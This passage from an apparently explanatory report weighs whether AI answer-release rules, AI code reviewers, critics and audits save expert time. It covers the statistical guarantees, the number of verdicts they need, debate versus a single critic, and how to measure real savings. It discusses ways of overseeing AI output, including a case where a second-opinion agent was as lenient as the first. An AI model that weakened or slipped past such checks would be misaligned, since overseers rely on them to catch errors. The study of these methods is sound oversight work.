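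An organisation that tested only the strict rule would need far fewer verdicts. About 200 would give it a 90% chance of approval if the true error rate were 1.2%. But it would have to choose the rule before seeing those verdicts, perhaps after a small separate trial.

Harder work requires more verdicts and brings less benefit. On a set of 1,676 difficult questions, no run approved a rule at the 5% limit, even with 800 verdicts, although the strict rule's measured error rate was 1.5%. When the researchers raised the limit to 10%, 22 of 30 runs with 800 verdicts approved the strict rule, and the average share released was 10.6%.

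The number of verdicts needed grows as the inverse square of the gap between a rule's error rate and the limit, so halving the gap quadruples the number. In simulations, 600 verdicts were enough when the gap was five percentage points, but a gap of one point required 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this growth, even one that chooses which answers to send to experts. Better AI therefore saves expert time both by getting more answers right and by reducing the number of verdicts needed to establish its reliability.

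The system can take a long time to save as much expert time as these verdicts use. If judging an answer takes as long as answering the question, the time spent on 5,000 verdicts is recovered only after another 20,000 questions, of which the system releases 5,000. The full set had fewer than 9,000 questions. The verdicts take much less extra time if the trial questions are real work that experts would have done anyway, as in Utah.

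Tolerance for errors matters at least as much. A simpler rule, which released any answer after three scores in a row of at least 0.90, handled 86.9% of questions with an error rate of 8.2%. An organisation that could accept that error rate would save far more expert time.

The study did not measure how many hours anyone worked. Its "expert" verdicts came from the benchmark's answer key, which the researchers corrected with AI help. They left out 377 questions whose answers they could not settle. The guarantee also depends on the models and the mix of questions staying the same. An organisation that upgrades its models has to collect new verdicts, possibly before the old ones have saved as much expert time as they took to collect.

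### Where debate fits into current practice

Neither the four pipelines nor the one Cho and Sun tested has two AI systems argue before a judge. Of these, OpenAI's automated reviewer comes closest to a debate, since it criticises a change that the author, often with Codex's help, can correct or defend. Cho and Sun's scoring model also criticises answers, but nobody decides whether its criticism is right. In Koren's trial in economic theory, a person ruled on one model's objections to another's proof. This was closer to a debate, but the trial covered only one problem.

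There are practical reasons to use a single AI critic. Trębacz notes that code review is already part of developers' routine, so a critic fits into it without a new procedure. A single critique also takes fewer resources than a full debate, and it worked about as well in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where the critic had no incentive to mislead.

In the audit by Wijk and colleagues, the agent that the investigators asked for a second opinion was as lenient as the first. An agent assigned to argue against each finding might have helped by directing them to the passages that contradicted the finding. But the investigators would have struggled to settle such disputes quickly, because the passages were hard to understand without their context.

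### What would show a real saving

A pipeline saves expert time if people spend fewer hours per item, counting all the hours, and no more bad work gets through than before. The hours have to include expert verdicts collected in advance, time spent on false alarms, audits and the repair of errors found later. Different records would settle the question in each case:

| Pipeline | What people still do | What would show a saving |
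|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code review | Act on comments or dismiss them | Minutes of human review per change, and later bugs in changes with a clean review |
| Mathematics manuscripts | Compare statements with theorems, and check proofs that have no code | Hours per manuscript with and without proof code, and errors found by fully checking a random sample |
| Audit of transcripts | Spot-check the agents' findings | Findings that agents missed or invented in a few transcripts that people read in full |
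| Utah's acne pilot | Approve, review afterwards, then sample | Physician minutes per patient, and harm among patients whose prescriptions nobody reviewed |

A small random audit contains too few defects to give a steady estimate of the detection rate. In an example from Jarmak, a sample of 100 items includes about two defective ones, so a single miss changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points. Adding known defects to the sample can give a steadier estimate, but the organisation then has to adjust the results to reflect how common defects are in ordinary work.

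Companies that check large volumes of code could measure the effect directly by choosing low-risk changes at random, having a person fully review half of them and leaving the other half to the automated reviewer. They could then compare the hours spent and the bugs found over the next few months. If 4% of fully reviewed changes later needed a fix, about 6,700 changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5%. In 2025, OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than seven times as many changes every day as the two groups combined.
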